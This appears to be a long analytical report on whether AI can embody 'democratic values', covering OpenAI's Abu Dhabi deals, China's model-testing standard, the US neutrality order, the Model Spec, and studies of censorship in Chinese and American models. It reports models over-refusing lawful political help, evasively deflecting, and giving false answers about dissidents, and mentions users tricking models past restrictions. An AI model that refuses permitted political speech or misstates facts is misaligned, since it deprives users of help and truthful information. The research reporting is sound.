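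In The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objects that "you can't conflate governments and humans," because human rights belong to humans. If a government does not protect free expression, she argues, supplying it with AI helps it consolidate control over its people. Supporters could answer that ordinary residents get ChatGPT too. That is a real benefit, but its size depends on what the chatbot will tell them and whether they can safely ask.

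Some China hawks in Washington also objected, but on national-security grounds. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States". He may be right, but a deal can benefit the United States without making anyone's AI more democratic.

The partnership has grown since. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and says that funds in the region are discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they join, OpenAI will have to judge the conduct of a government whose money it relies on. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are complete. The rest of the campus may differ from the original plan. Stan (2026), in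 *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the Emirates decided to replace the single site with smaller, hardened ones after Iran named the campus as a target.

#### A chatbot for the Emirati government

OpenAI had promised each partner AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country", without saying how far it would go to meet a government's wishes. In February 2026, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and G42 were tuning a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government to suit the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The public would still get the global ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

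OpenAI set out its limits the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). They come from its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, and they have two levels.

| Where the limits apply | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|
| Every deployment | No use for persecution or mass surveillance; no large-scale manipulation; no eroding of participation in civic life |
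| OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT | Localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented"; the user sees a notice of anything removed for legal reasons, and of anything added |

The notices are better than silent censorship. A user in Dubai who learns that part of an answer was removed because of the law at least knows the answer is incomplete and can look elsewhere. Albergotti also expects governments to find chatbots harder to control than social media, because users can trick a model into dropping its restrictions or run an open-weight one at home.

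But the promise about facts covers only the second level, and a version built for a government may not count as a consumer product. If it doesn't, the only protection against a chatbot that repeats the monarchy's line would be the general rule on manipulation, which OpenAI interprets. The consumer promise also has an exception. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says localisation may not override the document's firmer principles, except for "legal compliance". That exception is modest in a country where courts protect speech, but where the rulers write the law and insulting them is a crime, it could cover most of what a dissident would want to ask.

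### What democracies disagree about

Established democracies disagree about speech, privacy and force, so excluding the United Arab Emirates would not settle whose values the phrase names. For example, distributing a leaflet that denies the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, but the First Amendment protects it in the United States. Courts and elected lawmakers in each country support its rule. A model asked to write such a leaflet has to write it, refuse, or answer differently depending on the user's country.

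On privacy, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement in 2020 that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The EU has since banned social scoring and restricted facial recognition in public places, and no American federal law does the same. On the use of force, Britain, France and Germany have joined the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions. The United States has not joined, and it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

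Democracies are also divided internally. In their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic appealed to democratic values and the Department of War appealed to democratic elections. So the phrase can distinguish Germany from China, but it gives little guidance to a developer choosing between German and American rules.

### American control as a stand-in for democratic values

American control can stand in for democratic values only while the United States is reliably democratic, and V-Dem's latest assessment suggests that this is less certain than it was. The substitution is common in the holder reading, and it is appealing if people find it hard to agree on what democratic values are.

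V-Dem asks thousands of scholars and other experts to score countries and combines the scores into an index from 0 to 1. The index covers elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by courts and the legislature. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Within one year the country dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179, and it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for elections did not fall, but V-Dem updates it only in election years, so it still reflected the 2024 vote, which V-Dem rated free and fair.

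Other evidence is less alarming. Freedom House still rates the United States "free", though the country's score of 81 out of 100 is its lowest on record and the same as South Africa's, according to L'Orient Today. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that expert scores can exaggerate democratic decline, because pessimism may affect the experts' judgments. V-Dem's figures also predate the November 2026 midterms. The opposition won both houses of Congress in those elections, which means the country is still a democracy in an important sense.

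Even so, the case for a democratic lead rested on the assumption that accountable governments abuse power less, and V-Dem found the steepest decline in the institutions that hold an American president to account between elections. The United States still scores above China, which is among the lowest-scoring countries in the world, but "American" can't permanently stand in for "democratic". An export policy or a data centre may last for decades, and V-Dem's index moved this far in two years. Hendrix reports a stronger criticism from the former European lawmaker Marietje Schaake, who argues that American technology companies are helping to unravel the democratic international order by supporting the Trump administration.

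### The legitimacy objection

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) that even a company in a perfect democracy would lack the standing to choose a model's values. They start from the fact that reasonable, well-informed people disagree about moral questions such as assisted dying. In their view, when an AI system's output favors one side, the people it affects need a good reason to accept it. They consider two kinds of reason.

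An epistemic reason to accept a system's decision is that the system is likely to be right, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis. A political reason is that the decision came from a fair procedure, so even people who think it is wrong should accept it. For example, someone who loses a referendum on assisted dying has a political reason to accept the result.

Schuster and Kilov argue that three common methods of alignment supply neither:

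- **Crowdsourcing** collects many people's moral judgments, but a popular judgment can be wrong, and answering a survey is not the same as taking part in a binding vote.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The company chooses the raters, and nobody has authorised them to decide moral questions for others.
- **Constitutional AI** trains a model to follow written principles. The company usually writes them, and has no special claim to moral expertise.

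In *Democratizing value alignment*, Huang, Papyshev and Wong (2024) call the last two methods "authoritarian" because they concentrate power in developers and lack transparency. They propose giving users more control over the values that influence a model. Their approach treats a moral decision as a balance among competing principles rather than the application of one fixed rule. A user who cared more about honesty than kindness could then get blunter advice.

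Giving users more control over a model's values is attractive when the user is the main person affected, but it doesn't protect other people, such as a tenant whose landlord uses the model. An official who wants a list of a protest's organisers would welcome that control.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Companies can also point out that they don't govern anyone. A newspaper takes sides on assisted dying without holding a vote, and readers who object can buy another. This reply works for a chatbot that people choose to use, but it is much weaker when a government uses a model to decide who gets a benefit or a visa, because the applicant cannot switch to another model.

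#### A shared core of rights

Another reply is that developers don't need agreement on everything. People with very different moral outlooks can agree that governments should not torture prisoners or jail peaceful critics, and a model could act on that shared core while staying neutral on the rest. Gabriel considered human rights as one possible basis for such agreement. This has some precedent in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. OpenAI's rules against persecution and mass surveillance resemble such a core.

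This answer works well for the worst cases, and it explains why a company could refuse to help find dissidents without first settling every moral dispute. But people who agree on a right may still disagree about its limits, as Germans and Americans do about speech. Some governments also reject parts of the core. The United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's first partner, has never joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so a model that acted on those rights would sometimes have to go against its government.

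### Asking the public

Companies have also tried to gain legitimacy by asking people what they want, which is the beginning of the procedure reading. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

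Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, while both models reflected similar political opinions. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

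The method identifies shared values by discarding those that divide people. Participants split on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so the public constitution left the question out. The question will still come up when people use a model trained on that constitution, and the model's answer will come from the rest of its training, which no participant voted on.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a wider exercise. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and the Netherlands. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

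People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The overall figure probably overstates how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have picked the answers people like regardless of the Spec's rules.

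Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest for principled or practical reasons. It was less likely to change more basic rules. It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody outside the company confirmed that the new wording reflected what participants had meant.

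## Whether democratic values can be written as rules for a model

A developer has to turn a model's values into something that changes what the model does, no matter who chooses those values. The phrase "democratic values" is too vague to do this alone, since it doesn't specify, for example, whether a model may compile a list of protest organisers. But governments and companies have turned equally vague phrases into detailed rules, and in China the rules include numerical pass marks.

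### From a phrase to behaviour

Someone first has to turn "respect democratic values" into a rule that a reader could apply, such as "do not help officials identify people because they took part in a protest". Example cases then show what the rule still allows the model to do, such as estimating the size of a crowd.

Developers then train the model. Besides using human feedback or constitutional AI, they can show it good answers to imitate, or teach it the text of the rules and train it to reason about them before answering, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Finally, testers give the model requests it did not see in training and compare its score with a pass mark.

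The phrase can change its meaning at any of these steps. For instance, a model learns little from examples that are too easy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's latest rules because several reasons support the same answer. An example in which a stalker asks for a protester's address would have this defect. The model should obviously refuse, but the example would not show whether it may give the address to an official.

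Training can also go wrong when the examples are good. OpenAI warns in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A model might learn to refuse any request containing the word "protest", but still list the organizers of a protest march when asked for its "event coordinators".

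### China's rules and tests

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list of twelve such values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, so Chinese AI companies already have a legal duty to uphold a value the Party calls democracy.

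The duty's practical meaning depends on the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in a model's output and counts eight of them as violations of the core socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and undermining national unity. Most of the eight are threats to the state, and none is a failure to respect democracy or freedom, although both are among the core socialist values.

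The other risks would look more familiar to a Western reader. Nine concern discrimination, including discrimination based on beliefs, and others concern privacy and personal information. On paper, China tests its models for some of the values that the OECD calls democratic. But the standard covers services offered to the public, so it would not apply to a model that only the police use.

The standard sets these minimum requirements for testing a model:

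| What testers check | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% are free of them |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

Providers have to update the question banks at least once a month. The bank of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Without this bank, a model could pass by refusing to discuss Chinese politics at all. Researchers have measured whether Chinese models actually answer such questions.

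The standard also bars providers from training on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". A model may therefore have little information about a forbidden subject, and no refusal test would reveal this.

These tests are weaker than they appear. Each of the eight political risks needs only 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, or 2.5%, so a model could give a bad answer to every question about three of them and still score 92.5%. A model could also pass by luck. On a 300-question test, one that refuses 93% of forbidden requests overall would reach the 95% mark about one time in ten. Providers also write their own question banks, so they can choose questions that their models handle well. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

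### The US order on political neutrality

On 23 July 2025, the day that the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy, and leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles":

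- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

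Trump's order responded partly to a real failure by Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced images that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders. But the order defines neutrality oddly, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. They must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain documents from the supplier, including its acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works and where it fails. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results. The guidance contains no set test questions or passing score, so a supplier can show compliance mostly through paperwork.

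Testers could measure truth-seeking on questions with known answers, but neutrality is harder to measure. They could ask a model for one speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare the quality. Someone would still have to decide which disputes have two respectable sides, because a model that gives equal space to both sides of a settled scientific question would satisfy neutrality by violating truth-seeking.

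An accurate list of protest organisers would satisfy both principles because it is true and favours no party, but a list with invented names would violate the first. The order therefore covers fabrication that a list of forbidden uses can miss, though it allows exceptions for national-security systems.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Democracy is not one of them, though agency and care come close to parts of it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people include protesters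 on an official's list, even though the protesters are not using the model.

#### The red lines

The commitments closest to democratic values are still the "red-line principles" against persecution, mass surveillance and the erosion of civic participation. Mowshowitz found these unchanged in the new version.

These red lines go further than OpenAI's July 2026 principles for national-security work, which rule out only domestic surveillance, and only if it is "unauthorized or unconstrained". The red line on mass surveillance has neither limit. The two texts are consistent only if OpenAI does not count authorised programmes, or programmes aimed at foreigners, as mass surveillance, which would make the red line much weaker than its wording suggests.

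The red lines are also not rules for the model in the ordinary sense. They appear in an overview meant mainly for human readers, and OpenAI describes them as commitments that go beyond measurable model behaviour. A company can keep such a commitment by turning down a customer, whatever the model would do, so testing the model cannot confirm that OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

#### Whose instructions come first

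The part addressed to the model ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order, from highest to lowest:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products
3. Instructions from developers who build applications on the model
4. Instructions from users
5. Guidelines, such as those on tone, which the model can set aside if the context suggests that the user would prefer something else.

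When instructions conflict, the model is meant to follow the higher-ranked one. If two root rules conflict, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to do nothing by default. In September 2025 OpenAI placed the root rules above its own system messages, so the company cannot use a system message to switch them off for a particular customer. It could still train a different model for that customer, which is roughly what the Pentagon requested when it asked for "minimal refusal rates".

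Governments have no special place in this order. An agency that builds a tool on the model is a developer, and its officials are users. A court's warrant ranks lower, because the model treats attached documents as information unless someone with authority tells it to follow them as instructions. Officials at the Department of War could fairly object that OpenAI's rules outrank laws passed by Congress, except where OpenAI has chosen to incorporate the law.

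OpenAI has, to some extent, written democratic values as rules. By Mowshowitz's account, its description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information and not breaking applicable laws. A list of protesters' home addresses would expose private information, so the model would have a good reason to refuse an official's request for one. It would have less reason to refuse if the official wanted only the names of organisers who had already given interviews.

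#### Why OpenAI does not ask models to judge what is good for society

OpenAI rejects training a model to do what is good for society and letting it work out the rest, though that might be simpler. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." OpenAI objects that this approach would have the company judging morality for everyone. That is a good objection, but a ban on mass surveillance is a moral judgment too. However, people can read a short list of bans and argue with it. OpenAI adds that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would decide.

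The drawback is that when no rule covers a case, the model usually does what the person giving instructions wants. OpenAI is trying to reduce this problem. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgment where instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight." If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should point this out but leave the decision to them. That works well for a user about to send an angry email, but it protects protesters less, because the official asking for their names may have thought about it carefully and still want them.

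Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Under its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should refuse to help people gain power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To decide what is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks, and whether the action is open or secret. These criteria are closer to democratic theory than any of OpenAI's five values. They also leave more to the model, so a user would find it harder to predict what Claude will refuse.

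### Which rules are easiest to test

China's are the easiest to test, even though its wording is no clearer than anyone else's.

| | China's standard | US order and guidance | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Services for the public in China | Language models that federal agencies buy | OpenAI's own models |
| Main subject | Content of answers | Truth and political neutrality | How to follow instructions, and when to refuse |
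| Evidence of compliance | Scores on question banks | Suppliers' documents and users' complaints | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Pass mark | 90% for content; 95% and 5% for refusals | None | None published |

"Harming the national image" is at least as vague as "democratic values", but a provider can test for it because the state makes the final decision on which answers do harm. The provider only has to predict what officials will object to. Democratic values are hard to test for partly because courts, legislatures and newspapers in a democracy can disagree for years about what free assembly requires, and no ministry can settle the question by issuing a list of correct answers.

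The Chinese rules also mainly cover what a model says, which a tester can judge by reading the answer. To test for democratic values, the tester would often have to judge what the model is helping someone do. For example, a list of 40 names might be a guest list or a list of targets, depending on who asked for it and why.

OpenAI's rules are more open to outside checking than China's in one respect. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each, so they can show that a kind of behaviour has gone wrong but provide little information about rare failures. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

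None of the American texts compared here includes a test of a model for "democratic values" by name. Biden's NSM-25 required that any use of AI respect them, but the model testing it arranged was for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trump's order checks for neutrality through documents, which may not count as a test. The closest to a test for democratic values is the Action Plan's instruction to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. A model that never repeated the Party's line could pass that examination even if it listed protest organisers for any official who asked.

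### A rule for the protest list

Writing such a test would start with a rule. One for a model that public agencies use might read:

> Do not help identify, locate or profile people because of their part in a protest or other political activity. If a request concerns a specific crime other than the protest itself, and the official states the legal authority for the search, help find people the records link to that crime. Mark every uncertain match. Help as usual with work on protests that doesn't single anyone out.

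The model should allow these two requests:

- A city's transport office asks how many people to expect at Saturday's march and which streets to close.
- A detective has a warrant for the phone records of two named suspects, and asks whether either was near a building when someone set fire to it after a march.

It should refuse these two:

- An official with purchased phone records asks who organised last month's protests.
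- A ministry asks which of its 5,000 employees have attended marches, so that managers can review their contracts.

The hard case is a lawful order that conflicts with a protected right. Suppose someone at a protest of 20,000 people shoots a police officer. A judge signs a warrant for the records of every phone in the square during that hour, and detectives ask the model to name all the owners. The crime is specific and the legal authority is clear. But the answer would also be a list of nearly 20,000 protesters, and the police might keep it.

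The draft rule does not settle this, because being in the square links everyone to the crime a little. The model could comply, on the grounds that the judge has already weighed the right against the crime. It could refuse, which would protect the crowd but hinder a murder investigation. Or it could first return the phones nearest to the shot, without names, and ask the detectives whether they need more. The last option seems the best default, since it may be all the detectives need. If they insist on the full list and the warrant covers it, the model should probably provide it, because the judge has heard evidence and can decide better than a model that has only seen a spreadsheet.

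That answer depends on independent judges. Courts in the United Arab Emirates are not independent, so the same rule would let the rulers there obtain any list they wanted. A drafter could limit the exception to certain countries, but would then have to say which countries' courts deserve trust.

#### What the phrase leaves to the drafter

People who agree on "democratic values" could disagree about nearly every clause of the rule. If they think legality is enough, as the Department of War does, the model would accept requests involving the purchased phone records instead of refusing them. They also have to decide whether protesting can itself be the crime. The draft rule excludes this, but in Germany, an established democracy, leading an unregistered outdoor demonstration can be a criminal offence. And they have to decide whether protesters in a foreign city get the same protection.

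Whoever writes the rule must also decide how far the model should rely on an official's claim to have a warrant. The model cannot check the claim, so an official could type in an invented case number. The agency could fix this by connecting the model to the court's records, but that would take money and cooperation. Without that connection, an official willing to lie could get around the rule, though logging each request would make lying riskier.

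The pass mark is also a political choice. Suppose an agency sends its model 10,000 requests a year, and 100 of them are abusive. A model that exactly meets China's two refusal marks would refuse 95 of the abusive requests and 495 of the 9,900 proper ones. It would still produce five abusive lists, and more than four in five of its refusals would be mistakes, so officials would soon demand a model that refuses less. Determined officials could also get more abusive lists by rewording their requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give them a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A drafter has to decide how many proper investigations it is acceptable to block to prevent one abusive list, and that number can't be derived from the phrase "democratic values".

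### Law-following AI as a substitute

Existing law contains many of these decisions. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse orders that would require breaking it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to the person in charge and willing to commit crimes for them. They consider the proposal most urgent for agents that do government work, where such loyalty would be most dangerous.

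The law has advantages as a substitute for "democratic values". In a democracy, elected legislatures make the law, so a company does not have to choose the values. The law is also public, and developers could use centuries of decided cases as examples in training and testing. Where the law is well settled, as on reading private messages without a warrant, testers could check whether a model follows it.

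Existing law does not fit AI perfectly. Many crimes require intent, for example, and it is unclear whether a model can have it. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest giving AI agents legal duties without giving them legal rights. That way, courts would not have to treat an agent as a person to say what it must not do. Legislatures could adopt this idea gradually, starting with a few serious crimes and constitutional violations.

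The main difficulty is deciding what the law is when it is unsettled. Abuses of power often happen then, and the government usually has lawyers ready to argue that its plan is legal. If the model accepts their opinion, it will go along with programmes like the bulk collection of phone records, which a court found unlawful only after nine years. If it relies on its own reading of the law, a company's product is overruling the government on a question that no court has answered. A third option is a rule like the one for soldiers, who must refuse orders that are clearly illegal. This would stop the crudest abuses, but not those for which officials have prepared a legal argument.

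A law-following AI would still compile the original list if the official had bought the phone records legally. It would also be no safeguard in an autocracy, because a law-following model in Beijing would have to uphold the core socialist values.

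## Whether models built in democracies behave differently

The holder reading treats a model's origin as a guide to its values. The Action Plan, for example, aims for worldwide adoption of open models "founded on American values". If origin is a good guide, American and European models should behave differently from Chinese and Russian ones on the same tasks. Several teams have tested this, and the results depend on the task. Origin has a large effect on what a model will say about China, but much less on its general attitudes to authority or on whether it will help someone take power.

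### Which subjects models avoid

The clearest difference is in censorship. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate for any American model was 2.8%.

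Counting only refusals understates the difference, because some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese models might refuse more often because they are weaker, or because they were trained on text that leaves these subjects out. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, which should reduce refusals if gaps in Chinese text are the cause. Refusals did fall, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the two groups differed much less. This pattern fits companies obeying China's content rules, though the study can't prove that the rules caused it. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before those rules took effect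 in 2023, refused least, but its academic origins may also explain that. Seven of the nine models date from 2023. Every question was about China, so the study could not have shown whether American models avoid other subjects.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests in the voice of ordinary people seeking help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese and four American models answered them in English.

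| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy, such as the United States | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Changing a request's setting from abroad to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Kimi gave one user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed a user with the same petition in Chinese cities to official channels.

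The Chinese models also refused to help people organise (60%) more often than to help them express an opinion (33%), even when the organisers supported the government (54% against 24%). Liu and colleagues note that earlier research found the same priority among China's human censors, who leave up much criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the extra refusals for requests about China shrank by 42 points. But the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals will miss some of the censorship.

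Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence of a general difference between the two groups. In a separate comparison, they matched requests for help with things like rigging elections or staging a coup with non-political requests of similar harmfulness. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" would produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The result also depended on which American models were included, and the difference was -0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini.

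The table's results for American models are also a problem for the holder reading. These models refused almost no requests set in a democracy or an invented place, but they refused nearly a quarter of the lawful requests set in China. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, quotes a refusal that suggests one possible reason. In it, Claude Opus 4 warned that material criticising governments, especially for use in protests, could put people at risk. The worry is reasonable, but a model that acts on it will give people under repressive governments less help with political speech than people in free countries.

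Chinese models also differ from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 neutral political facts and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the neutral requests but 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% to 24%, partly because its developer's filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. But compliance by GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from 99% to 92%, a smaller drop than for any of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Z.ai is subject to the same laws as DeepSeek, so Chinese law does not by itself determine how much a Chinese model censors in English.

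### What models say about authority and governments

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen may still have no general preference for authoritarian rule. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, looked for such a preference in 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. By "authoritarian" they mean three tendencies that psychologists measure in people: support for harming others when a proper authority approves, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. They used three kinds of test:

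- Statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, for example that a country needs law and order more than civil rights. Models answered once by choosing a level of agreement and once in their own words.
- 120 short scenarios, each with five options for what to do.
- 1,000 realistic requests for political writing, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia.

The table gives the estimated share of authoritarian answers when models responded to the questionnaires in their own words.

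| Origin | Models tested | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 16.7% (DeepSeek V3.2) | 40.0% (Qwen3 30B) |
| European Union | 2 | 20.0% (Mistral Large) | 52.1% (EuroLLM 9B) |
| Russia | 4 | 15.1% (YandexGPT 5 Lite) | 79.0% (GigaChat 20B) |
| United States | 9 | 21.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 52.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

Where a model was built did not predict how authoritarian it was. Scores varied widely within each group, and a Russian model and a Chinese model had the two lowest. Rates were much lower in the realistic writing tasks, from about 1% to 8%. The models that stood out in those tasks and elsewhere came from the United States, the EU and Russia.

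These estimates are rough. Einwiller and colleagues used three AI judges and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. When they checked the judges against human labels, the judges had caught 38% of the authoritarian answers and had wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

estimated share = (share flagged − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

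For example, if the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the estimate is 20%. The correction is right on average but magnifies random error, so DeepSeek's true figure could be from about 7% to 36%.

The sample is also small, with only two Chinese models, and five of the nine American entries are versions of one family, Olmo. All the prompts were in English. The study is good evidence against a large, consistent difference between models built in democracies and those built in autocracies, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

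#### Leaders and governments

A model's origin and the language of the prompt matter more when models describe particular people. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared the moral judgments in models' descriptions of prominent and controversial figures from recent history. Western and non-Western models differed in their assessments of major figures in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model gave different assessments in Chinese and English. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

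*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors, combined an older questionnaire on authoritarianism with a score for how favourably models judge world leaders. Models generally preferred democratic values and leaders, but they rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin. They also often named authoritarian figures as role models. *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (2025), a summary of this work by Jin, Strauss and colleagues, reports that up to half of the political figures named were authoritarian, including the dictators Muammar Gaddafi and Nicolae Ceaușescu.

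These findings are compatible with those of Einwiller and colleagues, because a model can reject the statement that order matters more than civil rights and still describe its home country's leaders generously.

#### State media in the training data

Language matters partly because models learn from whatever text is plentiful in each language, and some governments produce a great deal of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of web text of the kind developers use for training. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

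The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on such text to test its effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect.

The team then looked for signs of the same influence in commercial American models. Nine research assistants compared translated, unlabelled answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

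The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what text they train on. But together with the Llama experiment, it makes a good case that foreign state media influence American models.

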